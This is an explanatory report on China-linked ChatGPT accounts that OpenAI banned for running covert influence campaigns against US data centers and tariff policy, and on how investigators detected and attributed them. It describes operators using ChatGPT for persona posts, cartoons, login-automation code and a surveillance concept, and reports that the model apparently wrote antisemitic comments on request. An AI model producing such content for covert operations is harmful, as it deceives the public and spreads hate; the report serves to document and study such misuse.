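# China-Linked ChatGPT Accounts and the Campaign Against US Data Centers in 2026

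## Background: covert influence operations and the dispute over data centers

On 10 June 2026 OpenAI announced in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that likely originated in China. One group's campaign, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", produced comments and images blaming AI data centers for higher household electricity prices. The other's, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy. On 27 August the social media platform X said its safety team had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts. About 200 of them had posted about AI and energy policy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate", according to the statement quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center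 messaging*.

Arguments about these accounts often conflate whether the operations existed, who ran them, and whether they had any effect. OpenAI was confident that it had found deceptive campaigns but expressed uncertainty about who was behind them. It saw "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the data center campaign's own activity.

### Terms

An influence operation is an organized attempt to shape opinion. It is covert when the people behind it hide who they are; OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) also includes hidden intentions in its definition. An operation can therefore be covert even if the news it posts is accurate. The accounts in the data center campaign, for example, linked to real news stories about power prices.

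An inauthentic account is a social media account that misrepresents who runs it or why, and its invented identity is called a persona. In the data center cluster, OpenAI found operators posing as US-based Chinese immigrants, workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors. OpenAI uses "cluster" to mean a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users it judges to be working together. The users write content with these accounts. The accounts that post it are on other platforms, such as X, and may belong to the same people. X's term "bot farm" means a large number of social media accounts that someone runs centrally, often with software.

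Attribution is the judgment of who is behind an operation. Investigators try to identify the country, then the organization, then whoever ordered or paid for the work, but they often have to stop partway. For the data center campaign, OpenAI identified the operators' likely employer, a private Chinese technology company with provincial-level government clients. For the tariff campaign, it could not establish which institution the operators belonged to. OpenAI labeled both campaigns "PRC-origin", which means that they came from China but does not establish that the central government ordered them.

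People in this dispute use the term "foreign influence" for state media as well as covert accounts. When a Chinese government outlet runs an English-language article about American data centers under its own name, readers can see the source and discount it. John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, distinguished articles that "overtly" try to divide Americans from "more disguised methods" in The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America’s tech debates*. The open material is often fairly dull. In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, Richards (2026) reviewed one company's collection of examples and found Chinese state outlets repackaging Wall Street Journal reporting on construction delays.

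Lobbying is a separate activity, in which people press officials on behalf of a client or a cause. US law requires most people who do this for a foreign government to register and disclose it. Technology companies that want data centers also lobby, as do groups that oppose them. A separate allegation is that Chinese-linked money reaches American activist groups. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, sorted the public claims into roughly three categories: ineffective bot farms, negative coverage in Chinese state media, and a billionaire's funding of fringe groups in the US. These claims should be assessed separately because evidence for one offers very little support for another. For example, finding a bot farm on X does not show who paid for the placards at a county meeting.

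### What an AI company, a platform and an outsider can each see

OpenAI was able to expose a propaganda campaign on a website it did not run because it had a record of what the operators typed into ChatGPT, the files they uploaded and the model's replies. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so the operators connected through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. The company has an in-house Intelligence and Investigations team for exposing such campaigns and has published threat reports since February 2024.

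ChatGPT records can reveal details of an operation that its public posts do not. X users could see a cartoon about electricity bills, but not the requests and reports behind the campaign. The operators of the data center campaign wrote their requests in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and repeatedly asked for posts in English. They also asked for code to automate logins across several platforms. They had ChatGPT draft and polish their internal work reports, which set out their aims and discussed how to keep accounts active despite platforms' efforts to find them.

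A few generated posts can also lead investigators to a much larger operation. In the Russian case that OpenAI published on 25 August 2026, the investigation began with a batch of AI-written social media comments promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI followed the links to a website of scholarly articles and sampled 36 of them, 34 of which had been copied from elsewhere on the internet. ChatGPT had been used only to help advertise the site, not to write the articles.

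However, an AI company can miss much of an operation. If operators write their own posts or use another company's model, OpenAI has no record of the work. In the tariff case, a related set of X accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT user data had been compromised, but none of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI connected them to the campaign by tracking which accounts reposted and quoted which others, which an outsider could also have done. An AI company also cannot directly count how many people saw a post.

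The platform has that count. It also has the technical signals that Renée DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, lists as hidden from outside researchers: IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection), login patterns, device information and connections among accounts. DiResta, who spent years at the Stanford Internet Observatory analyzing networks that platforms had removed, writes that a platform might be confident from such signals that a network was operating from China without knowing who ran it, whether the government directed it or whether it accomplished anything. A platform also has little information about activity on other services, and the operators in the data center case were making plans for Facebook as well as posting on X.

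Outside researchers can look across platforms, but they see only what is public unless a company shares more. Twitter, now X, used to share more. In October 2022 it gave researchers the posts of six inauthentic networks aimed at the US midterm elections, three of which it had connected to China and three to Iran. From these posts, DiResta and her colleagues found that 592,333 of 705,864 tweets, or about 84%, had no likes. In its August 2026 statement, X named no accounts and gave no figures on reach.

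In June, Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, said of a coordinated Chinese effort on data centers, "We haven't found much," according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). In August, he took an obscure hashtag from screenshots X had published and searched for it on a Clemson platform that keeps data from suspended X accounts. The search returned 90 posts, all from January, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* (2026). Posts from the campaign had therefore been public five months before he said he had found little. An outsider can miss a small network for a long time without a lead from someone inside.

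These observers also differ in what they stand to gain. OpenAI and Musk's companies need data centers. That is no reason to think OpenAI or X invented its findings, and Linvill's search found posts of the kind both had described. But outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's chat logs or X's login records, so they have to trust an interested company on claims that rest on those records alone.

### Why data centers became a political fight

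A data center is a building, or a campus of them, full of computers. AI companies train and run their models in data centers, so they need more capacity to build bigger models or serve more customers. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* describes the AI boom as relying on continued construction and reports that several Wall Street banks now cite political opposition as a risk to the whole sector. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) notes that OpenAI has pushed hard for new sites and has argued that they are a matter of national competitiveness with China. The Stratos Project, a data center development planned for Box Elder County, Utah, would cover 40,000 acres, and hundreds of people gathered to protest its approval.

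The objections are mostly local and practical. Data centers use a lot of electricity, and residents fear that their bills will rise to pay for new plants and power lines. They also worry about water and land. Texas governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who froze construction in August 2026, said he was looking at power demand five times what the state could currently supply. Many places have turned to moratoriums, which are temporary bans on new projects. *Lawmakers Warn China May Be Fueling US Data Center Backlash* (Eastman, 2026), published on a conservative blog in early June, noted a one-year ban in Seattle and a vote for a ban in a California city. By August, The Next Web had counted more than 500 moratoriums, after protests in 42 states, and a University of Pennsylvania survey had found 61% opposition to new local data centers. Much of this opposition came before the earliest post that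 Linvill recovered. Data Center Watch, which tracks the disputes, found that local opposition had blocked or delayed projects worth more than $150 billion during 2025. Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's team, also told reporters that "the debate existed already," according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*.

### Timeline

OpenAI did not say when it banned the accounts, so the dates below are those of posts and public statements.

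- Late 2025: Inauthentic X accounts began claiming that their ChatGPT data had been compromised. OpenAI later judged them likely to be part of the same X network as the tariff campaign.
- January 2026: Accounts on X posted the 90 messages about electricity capacity auctions that Linvill later recovered. Each account managed two or three posts before X suspended it.
- May 2026: After the approval of the Utah project, its lead investor, Kevin O'Leary, said protest organizers were "proxies for the Chinese government". He later said he had no evidence for this. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told Fox Business that places trying to build data centers were "getting bombarded" with foreign propaganda.
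- By 5 June 2026: Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had asked the White House and the FBI about foreign campaigns against data centers. Scott (2026), in *House Republicans Claim China Is Funding Grassroots Opposition To U.S. Data Centers*, reported their claim of "strong evidence". Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department for an investigation the following week, according to *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*. By then a report alleging that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists were working together was also in circulation; Michigan Public found little direct evidence in it, and several groups it named denied any Chinese funding or involvement.
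- 10 June 2026: OpenAI published its findings on the two clusters. An OpenAI official said this appeared to be the first time the company had seen a China-linked operation use its models to meddle in the data center debate.
- July 2026: The New York Times reported that China, Russia and others were trying to inflame the debate. It relied largely on an analysis by Alethea, a Washington threat-intelligence company, which told Richards that it had not tried to measure impact.
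- 27 August 2026: X announced the 200,000-account bot farm on its Global Government Affairs account.
- 28 August 2026: Business Insider reported Linvill's check. He had identified at least 59 of the accounts, none with any engagement (likes, replies, reposts and the like), and said some of the posts X displayed had already appeared in OpenAI's June report.
- 15 September 2026: A House Foreign Affairs subcommittee held a hearing on covert foreign influence. IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026) reported that Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute accused China of running bot networks and media campaigns against American AI, and in the same testimony said that Americans had "genuine concerns" about data centers.
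- 23 September 2026: Moolenaar and Jason Smith, another House Republican, alleged that China was exploiting tax-exempt nonprofits to fight data centers. House Republicans urged the Internal Revenue Service to look into the money, as Nomani and Mizell (2026), in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*, reported.

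## The "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts: what they asked ChatGPT for and what they posted

Albert Zhang, who investigates Chinese misuse of OpenAI's models, said at a forum event the company held on 25 June 2026 that the people running the data center accounts were active during the Beijing business day, when most Americans are asleep. He believed the operation began early that year.

The accounts wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese and asked for output in both Chinese and English. OpenAI describes Americans as their main audience and Chinese people living abroad as a second one. It has published summaries of the requests but no complete prompt, so outsiders have to rely on its paraphrase. The output is easier to check because some of it appeared on X.

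### From a newspaper story to a cartoon

OpenAI's most detailed example began with a regional newspaper's reporting on capacity auction prices. A grid operator, which balances electricity supply and demand across a region, uses a capacity auction to buy commitments from power plants and other suppliers to be available when demand peaks in a future year. It must buy enough for the hours of highest demand, such as a very hot afternoon, even if some of that capacity sits idle at other times. If the operator expects a higher peak, it needs more commitments, and the price tends to rise. The companies that sell electricity to the public pay for the capacity and generally recover the cost through bills.

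The operators asked ChatGPT for comic strips about this material and for short comments. They told it to focus the comments on rising capacity prices, attribute those prices to peak demand, present data centers and AI applications as the source of the new demand, and conclude that ordinary households ended up paying. The prices presumably came from the newspaper, but because OpenAI did not identify the paper, outsiders cannot tell how much of the rest came from its article and how much the operators added.

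A set of likely inauthentic accounts then posted the comments and images on X with hashtags such as #capacityauction. They also linked to real news stories about the auctions and about data centers' demand for power.

OpenAI did not name the grid operator either. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans China-linked ChatGPT accounts* connected the theme to PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. PJM's independent market monitor had already blamed data centers for higher costs, so the connection is a reasonable guess about the source material. The rest of the workflow looks the same whichever grid it was.

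The Next Web described images of executives and robots carrying bags of money while "ordinary people" bore the costs of the AI industry. Satter, reporting for Reuters on the day OpenAI published its findings, wrote that the sample cartoons portrayed the industry as greedy profiteers whose electricity use harmed ordinary citizens. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news story from the same day that covered both the data center and tariff campaigns, described some of the images as clunky and some of the messaging as too direct, and attributed this to a lack of familiarity with English and with what spreads online.

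Besides requesting new drawings, the operators gave ChatGPT generic images of the electricity market and had it add text supporting the idea that ordinary people were subsidizing AI infrastructure. *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026), OpenAI's web version of the case study, shows an original image of a data center and the altered copy that a likely inauthentic account posted on X. As OpenAI describes the edits, they added a message to a stock picture rather than faking an event or a place.

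OpenAI lists three hashtags, #datacenters, #capacityauction and #datacentersuccess, and the last two don't match how residents talk. Somebody angry about a power bill is unlikely to search for #capacityauction, and #datacentersuccess sounds like a trade association's slogan. An obscure tag is also a risk for a covert campaign, since it gave Linvill something to search for. OpenAI does not say whether the operators or the model came up with the hashtags.

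Nothing about the cartoons would have marked them as Chinese. Satter noted that the technology publication 404 Media had reported the week before on content farms, businesses that produce large amounts of material to attract clicks, using AI-generated images to make memes against data centers. A user who saw the cartoon of a robot with a sack of cash could not tell whether it came from a neighbor, a content farm or an office in China. OpenAI could tell because it could match the picture on X to a request in its own records.

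OpenAI says that the operators behind these posts posed as "Americans from a variety of backgrounds" and prints some screenshots, but it does not describe the profiles, their supposed home states or their posting histories. The mothers, clerks and investors on its list of invented identities belonged to a different task, unrelated to electricity.

### Dissidents and a former police officer

The same cluster of ChatGPT accounts also targeted Chinese critics of their government. The operators asked ChatGPT for publicly available information about Li Ying, an overseas dissident known online as "Teacher Li", and then for short comments insulting him, which they meant to direct at the X account his team runs. The model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. OpenAI says the operators also tried to harass other Chinese political commentators, including Lu Yiheng, Xu Chi and the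 X account @SydneyDaddy1.

OpenAI describes the refusals only in Li's case. It does not say whether the operators tried again in milder terms or wrote the insults themselves. It also does not say that the model refused the request for background information, which anyone might make about a public figure.

In February 2026 OpenAI had already described harassment of Li by a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement. *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a response from the dissidents' side, highlighted figures from that user's own work report, which described 300 operators in a single province and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI presents that as a separate case and has published nothing that places the data center team among those 300. But if the figure is roughly right, a chatbot's refusal to write an insult does little to stop people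 who have hundreds of colleagues able to write one in their own language.

Harassing dissidents is also an older practice than campaigning against data centers. Zhang said that the Chinese networks he tracked before the AI era posted largely in Chinese and targeted Chinese citizens who had bypassed the country's internet controls to speak more freely on Twitter. He saw this as an attempt to extend domestic control to foreign platforms. By his account, insulting Teacher Li would be routine for a social media team like this one, and its cartoons about capacity auctions would need explaining. OpenAI's statement that the cluster "primarily" targeted Americans suggests that dissidents were not its main target, but nobody outside the company can check that without a breakdown of the posts.

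The operators also asked ChatGPT to write messages from the invented Chinese immigrants to a YouTuber. The messages were meant to encourage a former Chinese police officer living in the US to talk about the failures of US policy. The operators wanted the officer to expose America's "dark side", a phrase OpenAI quotes. It is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether the YouTuber and the officer were the same person.

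OpenAI called this an apparently new tactic, and in theory it could work better than the cartoons. It relies on a real person who already has an audience, instead of a new fake account that has no followers or history and that the platform can delete. If the officer had agreed, he or she would have made the video sincerely, believing that fellow immigrants had asked for it. YouTube would have had little reason to remove it, and only the requests behind it would have been hidden. But OpenAI does not say whether the operators sent the messages, and it gives no sign that the officer said anything as a result.

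### The office work

Some of the operators' requests to ChatGPT were clerical. They had it extract usernames from text, put X or YouTube links in front of them, strip out hyperlinks and format data for worksheets. Someone keeping a long list of accounts in a spreadsheet would need this kind of help, but OpenAI does not say whether such a list held the team's own accounts, the people it was watching, or posts it had to report to a client. The operators also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. Working code could have saved them time logging in and out of many accounts, but OpenAI reports only the requests, not whether the team ever ran the code.

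The operators wrote in their work reports that they aimed to establish accounts that would last and seem credible, make attractive visual content to reach more people in their target regions, and keep the accounts active by anticipating how platforms would respond to them.

One report described a gradual plan for Facebook. The team would build personas with believable daily lives and start them off with lifestyle posts, current affairs, commentary and professional content. The accounts would interact with one another to spread the chosen messages while looking like ordinary users who happened to agree. The operators had studied Facebook's groups, pages, hashtags, recommendation system and account-reporting mechanisms. They proposed combining unpaid posts with paid advertising and continually testing which topics, formats and audiences worked. They also discussed backup accounts and ways to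 keep Facebook from linking the personas.

Spamouflage, a long-running network of inauthentic accounts linked to the Chinese state, had already mixed politics with harmless content. Its accounts would publish one political post and then four or five about subjects such as a Sichuan dinner or a beautiful mountain. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI, the first researcher to identify the network, named it in 2019 by combining "spam" and "camouflage". The Facebook plan was more ambitious because the harmless posts would have seemed to come from one consistent person whom other users might come to trust.

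The activity on X looked nothing like the Facebook plan. The accounts that Linvill recovered lasted for only a few posts about capacity auctions, so readers had no time to get to know the person behind them. Perhaps the team wrote the Facebook plan because the quick approach was failing. It might equally have written the plan first and never had the staff or budget to follow it. OpenAI doesn't date the document, so we don't know which came first.

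It is also unclear whether the team did anything on Facebook. OpenAI's threat report refers to posting on "multiple social media platforms", but all its examples from this cluster are from X, and it identifies no Facebook page, group or advertisement. At the June event, Nimmo said that, as far as OpenAI could tell, the operators "were operating on X and Facebook" and nobody was picking up on it. CyberScoop, describing the two campaigns together, mentioned X and YouTube. Nimmo knows the case, so his remark is some reason to think that Facebook accounts existed, but it doesn't show that the team carried out the program in the document, with its established personas and advertising. Meta, which owns Facebook, would have the records of any ads.

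The plan is also an unreliable description of what the team did because employees write work reports for a boss or a client. The likely employer here was a contractor with government clients, and its staff had a strong incentive to sound thorough. OpenAI took the document as a sign of a "more sophisticated workflow". It is good evidence of the team's aims, or at least of the aims the team wanted to present, but much weaker evidence of its competence.

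### What OpenAI did not count

OpenAI does not say how many ChatGPT accounts it banned, how many people used them, how many comments and images they produced, or how many X accounts posted the results. Without these totals, readers cannot tell whether the team spent most of its time on data centers or only a couple of weeks, or whether the published examples are typical or just the most striking.

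Such operations vary widely in size. At the June event, Nimmo said some feel like a dozen people in a room, each with a ChatGPT account, while in others a single user runs perhaps half a dozen social media accounts. An operation that OpenAI reported in October 2024 seemed to be running hundreds of accounts. It used the company's API, which lets software send requests to a model automatically, to have the model answer the same tweet as one personality after another. OpenAI describes the data center operators as a "social media operations team" making requests in ChatGPT, which suggests they were closer to a group of people working by hand than to an automated system. That inference rests on a few words, though, and the request for login code suggests the team wanted more automation than it had.

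The closest thing to a count came from outside sources. Linvill identified at least 59 accounts, and X gave a figure of about 200. Both figures are for accounts that posted, so the number of operators in Beijing's time zone could be much larger or smaller. Neither figure covers material that the operators generated but never used.

One of the investigators told the forum audience that OpenAI has to be careful about describing exactly how it detects these campaigns. That is reasonable, and publishing every prompt might help the next team avoid notice. But a rough number of banned accounts or matched posts seems unlikely to help anyone evade detection, and it would probably have made the campaign look small, which is what OpenAI says it was.

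### What the model added and what it refused

The most obvious benefit was better English. Nimmo said that Russian and Chinese operations had been "legendary" for bad English, and recalled a Chinese one from about 2018 or 2019 that posed as Americans on YouTube. One of its videos had a title about how the water of American democracy could no longer "sustain the boat of presidential rule". ChatGPT helped the data center team avoid such sentences by letting them give instructions in Chinese and get back a comment in plausible English. The operators of the Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August went further and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian.

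The hashtags suggest that the team could post grammatically correct English without knowing how Americans argue. ChatGPT may have saved them more work on pictures than on text. A comic strip about a capacity auction used to require an illustrator, or at least time and some skill, and the news would be old by the time the strip was ready. With ChatGPT, the team could start from that day's article and produce a strip with little effort, even if it wasn't good.

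The data center team took its subject matter from American newspapers and could easily produce as many comments as it liked, but it had no audience for them, and ChatGPT could not supply one. Nimmo illustrated this with a Russian operation that OpenAI had exposed in February 2026. One user asked ChatGPT for a batch of tweets about Ukraine, and investigators found six of them on X within about half a day. The tweets came from the same model and prompt, but the most successful had 155,000 views and the least successful had 57. One of the accounts posting them had 800,000 followers and another had 800.

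OpenAI reports no refusals of requests for data center posts, probably because those requests looked ordinary. Thousands of annoyed customers might ask for a short comment about electricity bills, whereas a demand for insults about a named dissident looks hostile whoever makes it. Nimmo gave an election example. An American who asks for a tweet supporting a candidate is using a creative tool, but a person associated with Chinese law enforcement who asks for almost the same tweet, to post from a fake account, is interfering. The model receives much the same words in both cases. Nimmo said that refusing to write any political tweet for anyone "would be overkill".

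This seems right, so people who judge a model's safety by what it refuses will miss most of this kind of misuse. To block the data center comments at the prompt, OpenAI would have had to block many real Americans complaining about their bills, on a subject where the company has money at stake, and that would have interfered with the debate far more than a few cartoons did. Investigators have to catch this misuse instead, and they can look at the language of the prompts, the working hours, the other requests and the accounts where the text appears. Nimmo said his team also has to test whether the user is just somebody commenting on their own country for their own reasons, and drops cases when that explanation holds up.

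The earlier law enforcement case was similar. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help that user plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. Editing reports is a routine use of a chatbot, but it was especially damaging in both cases because it gave an American company a written account of the operators' own work.

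Nimmo argues that using AI therefore does such teams more harm than good, since it helps them avoid language mistakes but exposes them to one more group of investigators. The 2024 API operation is a decent example. It went offline for about ten weeks after OpenAI banned it, because everything it posted depended on one point of access. It is unknown whether the ban hurt the data center team as much. X was already suspending its accounts, and OpenAI has not said what the operators did next. Nimmo's argument also has a selection problem, since teams that use AI without getting caught do not appear in his reports.

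Those teams could use other models. OpenAI reported in February that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasized locally deployed Chinese open-weights models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model and run it on their own machines, where OpenAI cannot monitor its use. It might also write the insults that ChatGPT would not. The operators of the "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts still used ChatGPT, through a VPN and against OpenAI's rules, to make cartoons attacking the AI industry, and OpenAI says it cannot determine why.

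## The "Tech and Tariffs" accounts and the false claims about ChatGPT data

The second cluster OpenAI banned had much less to do with data centers. Its users also wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese through VPNs. They mostly asked for short English comments and political cartoons, which likely inauthentic accounts then posted on X. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), the web version of the case study, identifies US-China technology competition as the cluster's most distinctive theme. The operators tied it to tariffs, AI, 5G mobile networks, industrial resilience, rare earths (metals that carmakers, technology companies and defense contractors need) and "new energy", a Chinese policy term that covers solar power, batteries and electric cars. They claimed that Washington wanted to dominate technology and write the rules for everyone else.

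The cartoons express this crudely. In one that Axios described, Trump wears American-flag pants marked "America First" and swings a mallet labeled "Tech Dominance" into a wall labeled "Global Future". Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026) mentions another in which he saws apart the ladder he is standing on. The ladder cartoon works better because people can understand it without knowing about the dispute. The mallet cartoon needs three labels, and few Americans complaining about tariffs would use the phrase "Global Future".

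The operators told ChatGPT to draw only Trump and to leave out China and its leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI doesn't explain why. The obvious reason is to disguise the source, since a cartoon with a dignified Xi would make people wonder who drew it. Workers in China may also have feared that the model would accidentally produce a caricature of Xi, which can get people into trouble there. The resulting picture showed only the American side of the trade war, and an American opponent of Trump could have drawn it.

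China had made the previous move. On 9 October 2025, its commerce ministry said that foreign companies would need a license from December to export products containing more than 0.1% Chinese rare earths. China produces over 90% of the world's processed rare earths. The next day, Trump announced export controls on critical software and an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, starting 1 November. The tariff would have raised the rate to 130%, compared with the 145% he had imposed that April (Ma, 2025, *Trump to hike China tariffs to 130% and impose software export controls*). It never took effect. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and Lowenkron (2025), in *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms*, reported that the White House was dropping the plan while China suspended its October controls for a year. American courts later ruled that the tariffs Trump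 had imposed under emergency powers were invalid. China has since extended the truce to 10 January 2027 while it waits to see what replaces those tariffs, according to Reuters' *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved when the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

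Tariffs were a topical subject, but the operators seem to have neglected the part of it that Americans felt most. In a Harris poll released in March 2026, seven in ten Americans said Trump's tariffs had made them pay higher prices, according to Axios. OpenAI's description of the cluster mentions dominance, rule-making and disloyalty to allies, but not consumer prices. In its conclusion, the company says that both clusters tried to connect technology policy to "everyday economic anxieties and geopolitical instability". The data center posts fit the economic part of that description, and the tariff posts fit the geopolitical part. OpenAI gives no example of a tariff post about prices, though there may be some among the posts it did not publish.

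OpenAI's *Operation "Uncle Spam"* (2025) describes an earlier Chinese network, which Meta had tipped the company off about, whose users asked ChatGPT for comments both supporting and attacking tariffs. They also invented US veterans who disliked the Trump administration, and gave one Bluesky account a "Veterans for Justice" logo. OpenAI thought the aim was to widen existing divisions, since the users often generated material for opposing sides in the same session. The later cluster, by contrast, had a definite position, and one of its users told ChatGPT to write content that would benefit the PRC. China-based operators therefore don't all take the same approach to tariffs, and a post supporting tariffs could also come from a fake account.

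### Other languages and other targets

The "Tech and Tariffs" operators also wanted content in Italian, Japanese and Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. They accused the US of isolationism, of seeking hegemony, and of betraying its allies because it valued profit over loyalty. Italy and Japan are US treaty allies and Taiwan relies on American weapons, so readers there could worry about being both abandoned and bullied, even though the charges of isolationism and hegemony are in tension. OpenAI does not say how much content it found in each language, or whether the Italian and Japanese material ever appeared anywhere.

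The operators asked ChatGPT for articles and large batches of short comments in Chinese, often specifying the number of comments, a character limit and a colloquial tone. Reuters reported that the comments were meant to be posted under Chinese-language articles. A few dozen such comments under a news story can make it look as if many readers agree, even if no single comment is persuasive. The comments went well beyond trade, praising the PRC, attacking the US and Israel, and harassing Chinese dissidents, whom OpenAI does not name in this case.

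Some of the comments repeated antisemitic tropes, such as "Jewish capital manipulates public opinion". OpenAI reports no refusal, and its wording implies that ChatGPT wrote them. That is harder to excuse than writing the data center posts, because a request for comments about Jewish capital is objectionable whoever makes it. The operators may have hidden the trope in a longer instruction, or reworded milder output afterwards. Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell whether the model's safeguards failed or the operators found a way around them.

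The operators also asked ChatGPT to propose a concept for an AI system that would monitor public opinion online. The system was meant to automatically gather "harmful" information from the social media activity of "key persons", store logs, download videos for large-scale content analysis, and send risk warnings. ChatGPT returned about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but gave no ideas for collecting it.

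OpenAI does not say whether the model declined that part or gave a vague answer. If it declined, that was reasonable, because any database textbook covers storage, while automatic collection from chosen people's accounts would make the system a surveillance tool. Still, the rest of the request made the purpose fairly plain, and a stricter model would have refused all of it. The answer was probably of little practical help, since 500 general words are far from a working design. The "Uncle Spam" users had made more specific requests, repeatedly asking for code and methods to extract profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky. They also used ChatGPT to help analyze people's characteristics and affiliations.

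### The claims that ChatGPT had exposed user data

From late 2025, a separate set of likely inauthentic X accounts posted variations on one story, in which the user's ChatGPT data had been compromised and their life had suffered as a result. OpenAI calls these allegations "entirely false". Johnson reported for CyberScoop that Ben Nimmo said the breach "never happened".

This seems right as a description of the accounts' stories, since a leak can't harm an invented person. But OpenAI's June report does not mention a real incident that autumn. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), published on 26 November, disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, an outside firm that OpenAI used for web analytics. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November. The attacker had exported data that could include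 users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers.

Most of the people affected were users of OpenAI's API. OODA Loop's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* reproduces the company's original notice, which said that ChatGPT users "were not impacted". OpenAI corrected this on 19 December, saying the incident had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help center tickets or logged in to the developer website. OpenAI said it had notified them along with everyone else affected. The attacker got no chats, passwords or payment details, and never entered OpenAI's systems.

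A few ChatGPT users' contact details did leak in late 2025, through a supplier called Mixpanel. That leak did not expose ChatGPT conversations, and it doesn't support the stories of ruined lives told by invented people. "Entirely false" is a fair verdict on the posts as OpenAI summarizes them. Readers could check that verdict more easily if OpenAI had published the posts' full wording and explained how their claims differed from the Mixpanel incident.

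A real person can also lose control of a ChatGPT account without any breach at OpenAI. SecurityWeek covered an earlier case in which someone advertised OpenAI logins on a hacking forum. The security firm Kela concluded that the logins appeared to come from a larger collection of infostealer logs, which contain data that malware steals from people's own devices. The complaints on X were suspicious because of the accounts that posted them, since a real user could make the same complaint.

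The data incident at Mixpanel, an OpenAI supplier, also complicates OpenAI's explanation of the timing. OpenAI notes that the false claims came as the trade conflict escalated sharply with Trump's announcement of the 100% tariff, and after a Communist Party meeting in October 2025 that made AI a strategic priority. It uses this timing to compare the case with earlier Chinese campaigns against foreign rare-earth companies. But it dates the first posts only to "late 2025." The tariff threat lasted about three weeks, and news of the Mixpanel incident broke less than four weeks after it ended. If the posts began in October, the operators could not have taken the idea from that incident, but if they began in December, a Chinese team or anyone else with a grudge against OpenAI might just have been exploiting the news.

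### How well the evidence joins the two sets of accounts

OpenAI could match the tariff posts to its own records, but not the data-compromise posts, because none of those accounts appeared to have used text from its models. A team spreading false claims about ChatGPT would have had good reason not to write them in ChatGPT, where OpenAI could read them. But the tariff team was not very careful, since it let OpenAI see its work reports. OpenAI would also have found no match if an unrelated group had written the posts by hand or with another model.

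The case for a connection therefore rests on how the accounts behaved on X. OpenAI says that the data-compromise accounts repeatedly interacted with the tariff accounts and amplified their posts. In the one example it describes in detail, a banned user had ChatGPT write a post about US intelligence agencies allegedly hacking mobile networks, and accounts that had complained about their ChatGPT data reposted it. Several accounts seem unlikely to have found an obscure account's post unless somebody pointed them to it. Fake accounts often share other people's material to look active, but they would normally pick something popular. Repeated reposts are better evidence than a single one, though OpenAI doesn't say how many it found or how much else these accounts reposted.

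The second piece of evidence is that accounts from both sets quoted the same tweet, by a verified X user with no connection to the operation, within a few hours of each other. This would mean almost nothing if many unrelated people had also quoted the tweet, but OpenAI looked at all the accounts that had quoted it, and every one appeared inauthentic. This makes coincidence much less likely and is probably the strongest link between the two sets. However, OpenAI does not say how many accounts there were, and if it judged them inauthentic partly because they had quoted the same tweet, the reasoning is circular.

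OpenAI had other grounds for suspicion. All the quoting accounts were created in late 2025, had few or no followers, and had published only a few posts at the time of the data-compromise campaign. X appears to have suspended all of them without prompting from OpenAI. These features help show that the accounts were fake, but they are much weaker evidence that one team ran them, because most crudely made fake accounts are new and nearly empty, and X suspends many unrelated accounts. The shared creation period would be stronger evidence of a single team if OpenAI had found that the accounts were created on the same few days.

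This is decent evidence that the two sets of accounts were coordinated, but weaker evidence that the same people wrote the posts. The same reposts and quotes would appear if one office ran everything and only some staff used ChatGPT, or if two teams shared a stock of accounts or paid the same supplier for reposts. X could probably tell these arrangements apart with its login records, but OpenAI was working from what it calls "open-source behavioral indicators".

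The body of OpenAI's case study says that the data-compromise activity was "likely part of the same X network", but the subtitle drops the "likely" and describes a single PRC-origin network that was "discrediting OpenAI". The evidence supports only the hedged version. Because OpenAI was also the target of these posts, the link would benefit from an outside check. Outsiders would need a list of the accounts and an archive of posts that X has since taken down.

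### The two clusters compared

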